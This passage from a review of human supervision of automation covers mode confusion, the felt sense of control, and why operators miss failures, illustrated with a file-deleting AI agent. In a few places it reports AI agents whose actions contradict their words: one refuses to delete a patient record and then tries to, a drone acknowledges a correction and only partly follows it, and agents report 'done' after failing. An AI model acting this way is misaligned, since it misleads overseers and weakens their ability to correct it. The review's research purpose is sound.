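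The diagrams can be very simple. For the captain's autopilot, Rushby recorded only which of four climbing or levelling modes was active and whether altitude capture was armed. He left out speeds and exact altitudes. His version of the pilot's model was simpler still: capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two agree if

the pilot believes capture is on ⇔ capture is armed or the aircraft is levelling off

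The search finds that this condition can fail after just three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot selects another way of climbing. The captain followed this sequence.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also includes the operator's task, the display and the manual. It tests whether the display and manual give the operator enough correct information to do the task reliably.

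The stored approval in the file task is a small example. The operator's diagram has two states, trial run and live deletion. Her approval moves the agent from trial run to live deletion, and starting a new folder moves it back. She thinks the agent waits for her after it finishes a list, so finishing a list doesn't change the state in her diagram.

The agent's diagram has three states, because a trial run can take place with or without an approval on record. When the agent finishes its list, it starts deleting if there is an approval and waits if there isn't. Starting a new folder returns the agent to a trial run but does not clear the approval.

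| Event | State in the operator's model | Actual agent state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the marketing folder | Trial run | Trial run, no approval on record |
| The agent finishes the marketing list | Trial run | Trial run, no approval on record |
| The operator approves | Live deletion | Live deletion, approval on record |
| The agent starts on the finance folder | Trial run | Trial run, approval on record |
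| The agent finishes the finance list | Trial run | **Live deletion, approval on record** |

The search would check whether the agent ever deletes files while the operator believes it is in a trial run. It does so when it finishes the finance list, but the problem starts one event earlier, when it begins on the finance folder. At that point the operator is still right that the agent is in a trial run. A display reading "Mode: trial run" would be accurate but useless as a warning, because it would look the same whether or not the agent was about to delete anything.

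The display would need to show something like "Trial run. Your approval from 2:05 still applies. Deletion starts when this list is complete." Barshi asks for this sort of information when he says that automation should show its state, any coming change of state, and any unmet condition for that change. Only trials with people can settle whether a busy operator would read the line.

A designer could also remove the problem by clearing the approval whenever the agent starts a new folder. No trial run could then have an old approval on record, and the search would find no disagreement. Teaching operators that approvals last all session would also correct their diagrams, but only while they remembered it.

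This fault shows why an exhaustive search is useful. Testing the agent on a single folder would never reveal it, because it appears only when an approval is followed by a second folder. Rushby makes the same point about simulator trials, which cover a small fraction of the possible combinations of events. He cites experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied this kind of search to driving in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for showing a car's internal state clearly to the driver.

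The method's weak point is its diagram of the operator's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Rushby thinks a plausible model based on training materials or expert advice is good enough for finding bad designs. That seems fair, because a fault that would mislead a reasonable person is worth fixing even if nobody has met it yet. But a search that finds no faults proves little about operators with different beliefs. The method also cannot estimate how often mismatches will occur, so it complements experiments like Sarter and Woods's.

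### What changes with AI agents

An autopilot's designers decide on its modes in advance, so an analyst can draw a diagram of the machine. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that today's AI agents instead form and revise a course of action while they run, using their goal, their memory and what they observe. Designers don't have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of states and transitions for the task. The argument is conceptual, but it implies that Rushby's method may lack the diagram of the machine that it needs to compare with the operator's.

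The method is still of some use here. Foster notes that an agent has to work within its permissions and available tools. Ordinary software with fixed rules can control those permissions, along with approvals and trial runs, and an analyst can diagram that software. The stored approval is a fault in this part of the system, so a search could find it without anyone understanding the language model.

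Much of the rest of the agent's state is harder to determine, partly because instructions come in ordinary language. A pilot selects a mode by pressing a labelled button. The operator of a file agent might instead write "tidy up finance, but be careful", which she and the agent may understand differently from the start. In *The Controllability Trap*, a conceptual paper on military AI agents, Sahoo (2026) calls this interpretive divergence and points out that a drone following fixed waypoints can't misinterpret an instruction in this way.

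Sahoo uses the term state divergence for a problem that develops over long runs. The agent's situation changes as it works, but the operator's understanding of it dates from when she last looked. Eventually her corrections no longer fit that situation. Suppose the file agent moves the old finance files into a temporary folder an hour into the job because it can process them faster there. The operator, who doesn't know this, writes "leave everything in the finance folder alone". The agent follows the order exactly, leaving the nearly empty finance folder alone, and keeps deleting files from the temporary one, including the tax records.

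Replanning can weaken a correction even when the agent understands it. In a scenario invented by Sahoo, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The acknowledgement makes the commander's mental model less accurate because it gives him reason to believe the drone has complied. Sahoo proposes comparing how much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction with how much the operator meant it to change. This is a sensible measure, but the 40% figure comes from the scenario rather than an experiment.

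To address state divergence, Sahoo suggests that agents regularly summarise their state for the operator to confirm. An agent that misses a confirmation may take only reversible actions. The proposed score for this depends on how recent the last summary is, so it can stay high after the summary becomes wrong. This would happen if the operator confirmed "trial run" one minute before the agent started deleting. Sahoo also proposes that agents immediately report any important change, which would deal with this problem, but the agent has to recognise which changes are important.

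An agent can hand part of its work to subagents, which gives the operator more states to track. The main agent might pass the finance folder to a subagent with the instruction "delete files older than three years" and leave out "list them first". The operator could then be right that the main agent is still in a trial run but wrong about what is happening to the files. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that agents can acquire subagents after testers have certified the system. An agent with a memory can also change from one week to the next without anyone announcing an update, so an operator who learned how it behaves in March may have an outdated mental model in April.

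Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents all erode the operator's mental model and leave her less time to step in. The review supports this only as an argument about what existing tests assume, because it didn't measure operators' mental models. The researchers left the assessment of human supervision for later work, partly because it requires studies with human participants.

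Because the operator can't see all this activity, they depend heavily on what the agent reports. *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction* (Lewis, 1998) described an agent as an intermediary that responds to requests. With the direct manipulation that Shneiderman favored, someone who drags files to a recycle folder can see them go, whereas someone who asks an agent to do it gets a reply that may be wrong, as some of the Reddit users in Mittal and colleagues' study discovered. Some developers also accept an agent's plan as proof of what it did.

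Experimental evidence also suggests that agents' words and actions can differ. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, access to files and a programming tool. Each agent had up to ten turns to deal with a request. The researchers scored what it declared separately from what it did, and recorded whether it made the same tool call three or more times in a row.

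In one run, an agent was asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun". It refused in writing, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would delete the record. An operator who read only the refusal could reasonably have stopped monitoring. In another run, an agent with a harmless task correctly calculated a company's average profit in its first few turns, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Anyone watching its activity would naturally have assumed that it hadn't finished.

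Yu and colleagues saw similar patterns in several models, so the patterns were not specific to one product. But they used only four tasks, and all seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study can't establish how common the problem is now. They also scored strictly, counting any tool use after a harmful request as a failure to act safely, even opening a file without changing it.

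The study had no human operators, so it measured a condition that could mislead people but not how often people are misled. The papers by Sahoo, Foster, and Richard and colleagues do not measure that either. Measuring it would require interrupting operators during a job, as Sarter and Woods questioned their pilots in flight, and comparing what the operators believe the agent is doing with the agent's log.

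## Experiments on the feeling of control

An operator who believes that her file agent is still in a trial run can feel in control while the files disappear. To learn how closely that feeling follows the facts, psychologists vary how much of a task people do themselves and record what they feel. They call the feeling the sense of agency, meaning a person's experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. (The agency in question is the person's and has nothing to do with software agents.)

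### Ratings and intervals

The simplest measure is to ask people, after a task, to rate how much in control they felt or how strongly they felt that they had caused something to happen. They may answer partly from what they know about the set-up, such as who pressed which button, so a rating can reflect reasoning as much as feeling.

Another measure uses an oddity of time perception. When people deliberately do something that has an effect, they tend to judge the interval between the act and the effect as shorter than if they hadn't acted. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002 and called it intentional binding. In the original procedure, which *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes, people watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. If the key causes the tone, the press seems later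 and the tone seems earlier. Many later experiments just ask people to estimate the interval, which gives:

binding = estimate when the person did not act − estimate when the person acted

In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) had people press a button in virtual reality and estimate the delay before a tone, which came 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds later (467 on average). Estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when people pressed the button and 308 when the button went down by itself. The difference of 37 milliseconds is the binding. The estimate of 271 is also 196 milliseconds shorter than the true average, but Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, warn against treating that error as binding. People misjudge short intervals in many situations, including when they have done nothing.

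### An aircraft with four levels of automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory but had no particular flying expertise. Each followed an aircraft along a planned route on a screen. When another aircraft got in the way, the display circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a sound confirmed the command, and 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later a message reported whether the conflict was over.

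The automation always detected the conflict, but the other steps depended on the level of automation.

| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Automation | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Automation | Automation | Person |
| Full automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

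Participants completed nine trials at each level, three with each delay. After every trial they estimated the time between the command and the message, on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each set of nine trials they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step the automation took over, participants estimated longer intervals and gave lower ratings. At three of the four levels, they pressed the same button just before the interval began, so the differences among those levels must have come from what they had or hadn't done before pressing it. The researchers correlated each participant's interval estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was -0.84, which is negative because a longer estimate means less binding.

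That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on four points and both measures moved steadily in one direction as automation increased. The number of times a participant touched the controls would also have correlated strongly with the ratings, though it doesn't measure feeling. The interval estimates have other problems. No comparison condition showed how people at each level would judge the same interval without pressing anything, so the differences may only reflect how being busy affects people's judgment of time. Under full automation, people had no press of their own, so they timed the interval from the green light. At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no significant difference. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies by task, which is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

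The ratings are firmer evidence. They matched who did what in the simulator, where responsibility was always clear. Berberian and colleagues caution that such judgements often fail to match actual control when it is unclear who is responsible for an event. Responsibility is less clear to an operator who approves one list of files at 2:05 and sees different files disappear at 2:30.

The wording of the question also limits what the ratings can show about supervision. Participants rated how far they had *caused* the manoeuvre, but someone who watches a reliable autopilot and could take over at once has plenty of control without causing anything. The experiment therefore shows that people who do less feel that they did less, but not whether they would also feel less able to step in. The researchers left for later work the question of whether people who feel more in control perform better.

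### What the shortened interval measures

Researchers still disagree about whether binding has much to do with control. Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues had people in virtual reality press a button, watch a virtual hand press it, or see it move by itself. Watching the hand produced as much binding as pressing the button. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), an account by one of the experimenters, explains the idea behind the test, which is that the brain may perceive any events that seem to share a cause as closer together in time, whether or not the person intended them.

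Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated the experiment three times with 26 people each and got a different result. In their closest copy of the original, estimates averaged 378 milliseconds when people pressed the button and 410 when they watched the hand press it, so acting did matter. But Kong and colleagues had found no difference between people who pressed a key themselves and people whose finger the experimenter pushed down. Estimates in both cases were shorter than when a light bulb came on without any key press. Kong and colleagues advise caution in using binding as a stand-in for the sense of agency.

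Binding is also inconsistently related to what people report. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, found no correlation between the two. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a 2026 experiment with virtual bodies, time estimates and ratings correlated in only one of six conditions. These results don't contradict the -0.84 from the flight simulator. Berberian and colleagues tested whether both measures change when the same person gets more automation, while the later studies tested whether people who score high on one measure also score high on the other, and mostly found that they don't. A company therefore couldn't use the interval test to identify the operators who feel most in control.

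A low binding score may not indicate a loss of control. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that binding fell as people learned when to act, though only under certain kinds of feedback. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), binding tracked the control that people reported when they worked with another person, but not when they worked with a computer. Ratings look like the better choice for studying operators of AI agents, because perceived control includes what the operator believes she could do if something went wrong, and the timing of a button press can't capture that.

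### Control that people feel but do not have

People's ratings of their own control can be badly wrong, however. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which people watched themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that the helper's hands appeared where their own would be. People felt more control over the helper's hands when they heard an instruction before each movement, but not when they heard it afterwards. An operator who reads an agent's plan and then sees the agent carry it out is in a loosely similar position, because the agent's actions match a thought she has just had.

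People can also feel more in control when a task goes well. The same review reports a game in which people shared the steering of a robot with its automation. Their feeling of control depended on both how much authority they had and how well the task went. A longer delay before the robot obeyed and messages about what the automation intended made no difference. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people moved a dot on a screen and the computer ignored their incorrect commands. When the dot responded slowly, which made the game very hard, people felt more control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. The help reduced their influence over the dot but improved their results. An operator whose agent usually does good work may overrate her control in the same way.

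The best-known evidence for false feelings of control comes from gambling. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets; some chose their own and others were given one. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen named prices nearly 4.5 times as high as those who had not, according to *The Deployment of Personal Luck*. In another experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, people could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had become involved with their ticket over several days, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of those who had received it all at once.

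Langer's lottery results have other explanations. People may like a ticket they picked, or expect to regret selling it if it wins. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choice itself creates the illusion of control, and found that it rarely did. In one experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 5.49 for those who chose and 5.45 for those who didn't. People did feel more likely to succeed when choosing actually improved their chances.

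When choosers did seem more confident, Klusowski and colleagues traced this to beliefs people already had. Suppose 30% of people think the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all of those people take the middle ticket and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of those people, or 10% of the whole group, get the middle one. The choosers therefore look more confident on average, even though choosing did not raise anyone's confidence.

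For automated agents, this suggests that a meaningless choice does little by itself. But the people in these lotteries usually knew the options were equivalent, and an operator often doesn't. If a file agent offers a "careful" mode and a "fast" mode that work identically, she has good reason to think the careful one is safer, and her false confidence would come from the label.

### A small adjustment

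People's willingness to rely on a system can also be out of proportion to their control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. A ranking of 70 meant the student had done better than about 70% of others. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

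Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Most that adjusting could cut the average error |
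|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 percentiles |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 2 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 5 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 10 percentiles |

Adjusting every forecast in the right direction could reduce the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best when people could change each forecast by up to two percentiles, and to 7.5 when the limit was ten. People were almost equally willing to use the model under either limit, and Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that they wanted some control but not necessarily more of it.

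The experiment recorded what people chose, not how much control they felt, so it is indirect evidence about perceived control. Choosing the model was reasonable. People who could adjust it made smaller errors on average than those who couldn't, because more of them used it. The risk is greater with a less trustworthy system, where being able to make a small adjustment might persuade an operator to accept an agent whose serious mistakes she still can't correct.

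People may also underestimate the control they have. In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control people had over the colour of a screen. According to Collins in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people whose mouse clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time overestimated their control, while those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it. Part of this may be arithmetic, because someone with no control can't guess too low. The finding also needs independent support, because doubts have arisen about data in other papers that Gino co-wrote. Her co-authors responded by recording the origins of the data in their joint work at Many Co-Authors, a site that includes the 2011 paper.

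### Experiments with AI assistants and agents

Few experiments have compared felt and actual control when people give instructions to a computer. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) came close in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, which used a game. Players pressed a left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a ghost moved that way, winning or losing them ten points. In other rounds they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random, so they had no control over it.

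Players mostly rated themselves as having caused the ghost's movement when they used the arrows and as not having caused it when they used the space bar. In both cases, though, their interval estimates showed binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively felt control over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome, even when they later judged that they had caused it.

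The conclusion about instinctive feeling is shaky. The interval ran from the computer's voice to the movement, so it didn't include the player's own act, and the experiment had no condition without a key press to serve as a baseline. The ratings don't have this problem, but the computer always responded correctly to the arrow keys, so nobody had to judge their control over a machine that had done something else without alerting them.

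*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which people worked with AI agents that edit spreadsheets. A plan mode let them follow the agent's actions and step in by hand. They almost never used these features but said the features gave them a sense of control, and most of the measured results were similar with and without the plan mode. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had similarly found that ways of steering AI tools for computational notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, made people feel more in control without changing how well they did.

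The feeling could still have been accurate. A driver who never touches the emergency brake has more control than one whose car lacks it. The spreadsheet users had actual control only if they would have noticed a reason to step in, and similar results in ordinary work can't show whether they would have.

Other recent studies measure only how much control people feel they have. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users and found average scores of 4.22 for satisfaction but 3.33 for perceived control. The two were modestly correlated (0.32), so apparently many people like what a chatbot produces without feeling that they control it. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight practitioners rated the effect of their creative AI tools on their sense of agency as roughly neutral.

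A better study would give operators a realistic job, plant faults at known times and record which faults the operators noticed, understood and corrected before they caused harm. Before revealing any faults, the researchers would ask a specific question: "If the agent deleted a file that the company must keep, how likely is it that you would save the file?" Suppose 20 operators give an average answer of 80%, and each faces five such deletions. If together they save 45 of the 100 files, their perceived control exceeds their actual control by 35 percentage points.

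The study would also need to vary real control and reassurance separately. For half of the operators, deleted files could go to a recycle folder, while for the other half the agent would erase them immediately. Within each half, some would see a plain log and others a friendly message that everything is fine. If the message raised their forecasts but not the number of files saved, it would create false confidence. The job would have to be long enough for attention to drift, with few enough faults for operators to relax. Some operators should answer the question only at the end, because asking it halfway through would remind them to check on the agent.

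### Using the feeling

The feeling of control helps designers predict whether people will accept a system, and it may also affect how people work with it. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they control, and argue that operators who lose the sense of agency may disengage from the task. They mention a proposal to keep operators engaged by giving them an illusion of control, and note its ethical problems. The proposal also has a practical problem, which is that an operator who feels in control may stop watching because she thinks nothing can go wrong, rather than keep watching because the job feels like hers.

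Operators may rate their control higher after a redesign without having gained any, because the agent gets better results or its messages are more soothing. Low ratings are also ambiguous, since developers who report having little control over their coding agents may be right or may be overlooking controls that work.

People tend to notice their sense of agency most when an action doesn't turn out as they expected, so an operator who suddenly loses the feeling of control has good reason to check the agent. Still feeling in control is no reason to skip the check, because a fault she can't see won't disturb that feeling. She can learn more about her actual control than from the feeling by deleting a harmless file and trying to restore it, or by pressing stop and counting how many files the agent deletes before it halts.

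## Experiments on why operators miss failures

An operator can learn from restoring a harmless file whether she could undo a fault she had noticed, but not whether she would notice it. In the file task, she could miss the loss of the tax records because she is busy with the budget and doesn't look at the log. She could also look at the log as "finance/2021" scrolls past without registering the words. Or she could read the line and see no problem, because she doesn't know the seven-year rule or believes the agent is doing a trial run.

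An operator can miss a failure because she doesn't look, looks but doesn't notice it, or notices it but doesn't understand it. A reminder to check the log helps an operator who isn't looking, but not one who would misread what she saw. Psychologists have studied all three faults since the 1940s, mostly with dials, radar screens and simulated aircraft, but few of their experiments isolate just one.

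### Looking without seeing

During the Second World War, Allied aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, recounts that the observers missed more blips as a watch went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

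Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, reduced monitoring to its simplest form. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times each half hour it made a double step, which the participant had to report. Over a two-hour session, participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

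A typical participant missed about two of the 12 double steps at first and about three of 12 afterwards. Most of the decline came early, which fits Bainbridge's warning that effective attention lasts about half an hour. But people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, so the result supports only a weaker version of her warning. Whether that detection rate is enough depends on how serious the consequences of a miss are.

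Participants in the Clock Test had only one thing to watch and didn't have to interpret it, so the test comes close to isolating looking without seeing. Some of the misses may still have happened while participants were glancing away.

More misses don't necessarily mean that people have become worse at seeing the signal. They may have become less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which here are reports of a double step when there was only a single one. It measures a person's ability to tell signals from non-signals as:

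d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a participant's hit rate falls from 85% to 73% while her false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. Her d′ stays at about 2.7. She can tell the steps apart as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before she reports anything. If her false alarms had stayed at 5%, her d′ would have fallen to about 2.3, which would mean she had become worse at telling the steps apart.

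An operator who has watched thousands of harmless deletions could easily become more reluctant in the same way, because each one gives her a little more reason to assume that the next odd-looking line is harmless too. She might see the finance folder in the log, feel a slight doubt and do nothing.

Operators may also miss failures because their minds wander. In *Influence of Automation on Mind Wandering Frequency in Sustained Attention*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 17 people do an obstacle-avoidance task for 40 minutes by hand and 40 minutes with automation. The participants found the manual version more demanding, and their minds wandered significantly more often in the automated one.

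*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) found that the automation's reliability made no difference to how often people's thoughts drifted to something unrelated to the task. People were less engaged in the task when their thoughts drifted.

In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues had linked mind wandering to the difficulty people have in taking over from automation. These experiments support part of that argument by showing that automation can make minds wander. They don't show how many failures people miss as a result, and seventeen people are too few to estimate precisely how much mind wandering increases.

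### Not looking

Mackworth's participants only had to watch. Most operators also have other work and must decide how much attention to give a system that usually runs without their help. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation with a simplified set of cockpit tasks.

Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed the fuel in several tanks and monitored a group of engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most of the gauge faults, and participants had to notice and correct the ones it missed. They worked through four half-hour sessions, with 16 gauge faults in each ten-minute block.

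For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it corrected either 14 or nine of the 16 faults in every block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Averaged across participants, the automation was equally reliable in both conditions, but people whose automation was constant noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for people whose automation varied.

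Both groups worked for the same length of time, so fading vigilance alone can't explain the difference. The faults weren't hard to see either. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor only the gauges, the participants detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. People with steady automation probably moved their attention to the joystick and the fuel tanks. This experiment is therefore the best evidence here that operators miss failures because they aren't looking, although we can't tell from a count of missed faults where people were looking.

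The researchers described the result as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Whether it shows complacency depends on how much checking the task warranted. A person doing three jobs would miss some faults even if she divided her attention perfectly, and people have good reason to check automation more often when it keeps changing. But the automation missed two faults every ten minutes at the higher steady setting and seven at the lower one. Those rates are high for a system that people were supposed to oversee, so a detection rate of 33% does look like too little checking.

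*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. It also concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

The evidence from partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but that the overall results are mixed. Findings also differ on whether these systems reduce mental workload.

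### Following an aid that is wrong

Many operators rely on a second system, such as an alarm or a program that recommends actions, to know when to look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied the mistakes people make with such an aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experiment used a basic flight simulator and 80 student volunteers. Half the students had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments.

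The computer aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to flag an event that needed a response. Students without the aid responded to about 97% of these events, while students with it responded to about 59%. Missing an event because an aid didn't flag it is called an omission error.

At other times the computer recommended the wrong action. Students followed the bad advice in about 65% of cases, although it contradicted their training and the instruments in front of them, which were always correct. Doing something wrong because an aid recommends it is called a commission error. The tendency to make both kinds of error is called automation bias.

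These percentages cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they don't show whether people are better off with such an aid overall. They do show that correct information on the panel wasn't enough to prevent errors. Operators seem to have taken the aid's silence as a sign that nothing needed attention.

The experiment can't fully distinguish a failure to look from the other two faults. A student who followed bad advice may have failed to check the instruments, or checked them and trusted the computer more. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that, for alerting systems, "over-reliance" is a misleading name for errors that have several causes. A doctor might study a faint mark on an X-ray carefully and then decide that it is harmless because the computer hasn't flagged it. Telling her to be less complacent wouldn't address the error, because she had already examined the mark.

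Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated missions in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is weak evidence that a sense of accountability prevents mistakes, because the researchers found the pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable.

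When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were not there. This makes interviewing operators a less reliable way to investigate missed failures. An operator may honestly report that she checked the folder names and saw nothing wrong, even if she never looked at them.

### How much the word "done" is worth

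When an agent reports success, operators conclude that nothing needs their attention, just as they do when an aid is silent. The report is weak evidence of success if the agent would usually send it after a failure too.

Suppose that an agent fails in 2% of its tasks. It reports "done" after every task it completes properly, but also after 90% of the tasks it gets wrong. The chance that a task has failed, given that the agent has reported success, is:

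P(failed | "done") = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.018 / 0.998 ≈ 1.8%

The operator should put the risk at 2% before reading the message and at 1.8% afterward, so she learns almost nothing from it.

Now suppose she adds an independent check that passes every good result but only 20% of failures. In the file task, the check could search the remaining files for each record the company must keep. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 tasks.

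| | Good results | Failures | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% |
| The agent reports "done" | 9,800 | 180 | 1.8% |
| The agent reports "done" and the check passes the result | 9,800 | 36 | 0.4% |

The check catches 144 of the 180 failures that the agent reported as successes, because failed tasks usually don't pass it. The agent usually reports "done" even when it fails. Such a message can be useless even if the agent has an excellent record. If an agent failed in only 0.1% of tasks, most of the operator's confidence should come from that record and very little from the message.

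The review's independence matters a great deal. Suppose the operator instead has the agent review its own work, and its original misunderstandings lead it to pass 80% of the failures it has already reported as successes. Then 144 failures remain undetected, and the risk of failure after a pass is still about 1.4%.

Real checks also reject some good results. If the independent check rejected 5% of them, it would raise 490 false alarms along with the 144 correct ones, so 77% of its alarms would be false. An operator who got used to dismissing alarms could lose much of the check's benefit.

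The same numbers can be used as a rough test for complacency. If we count only tasks that the agent reports as done and ignore false alarms, a check catches a failure about 1.4% of the time. At three minutes per check, the operator spends about 208 minutes for each failure she catches. Checking is therefore worth her time if an undetected failure would set her back by more than about three and a half hours of work. Losing the tax records would certainly set her back by more than that, but misfiling some holiday photographs probably wouldn't.

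### Seeing without understanding

An operator who watches carefully and gets truthful reports may still be slow to take over. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a simulated car-navigation task. Participants made some decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. The researchers varied how much of each decision the participant made.

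| Level of control | What the expert system did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Made the decision |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Chose an option |
| Consent | Chose an option | Agreed before the system acted |
| Veto | Chose an option and acted on it | Could stop the system |
| Full automation | Chose an option and acted on it | Had no part in the decision |

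The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide on their own. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually all along. The intermediate levels of control did less harm.

The researchers also tested participants' situation awareness, with separate questions about what they had perceived and what they had understood. People who worked with automation knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as those who worked manually, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for their goals. People with lower situation awareness also tended to be slower after the failure.

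Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including fading vigilance, complacency, lost skill and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route compares the options and works out why one is better, while a person watching a program choose can read the same information without doing either. When the program stops, the person watching has the facts but has not thought about how they fit together.

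The participants' answers support this explanation. If they had stopped looking at the screen, or had looked without taking anything in, they should have done worse on the basic facts too. The experiment was also short, so their skills had little time to fade.

Some of the delay may instead have come from having to start an unfamiliar task, however well people understood the situation. People in the manual condition had been making unaided decisions throughout the session, so they were better practised at what everyone had to do after the failure. The correlation between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't rule out this explanation.

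The experiment also did not test whether participants would notice a failure. They knew that the expert system had failed because it stopped giving them decisions, but the operator of the file agent gets no such warning when the agent reaches the tax records. The result therefore applies only to how long she takes to diagnose a problem after she has found it. Passive watching could lengthen that diagnosis, as lack of practice does.

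Endsley and David Kaber looked more closely at which parts of a task people should keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked on a dynamic control task, sharing these functions with a computer in different ways, and the automation failed several times.

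Performance in normal conditions improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action. But people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out actions themselves.

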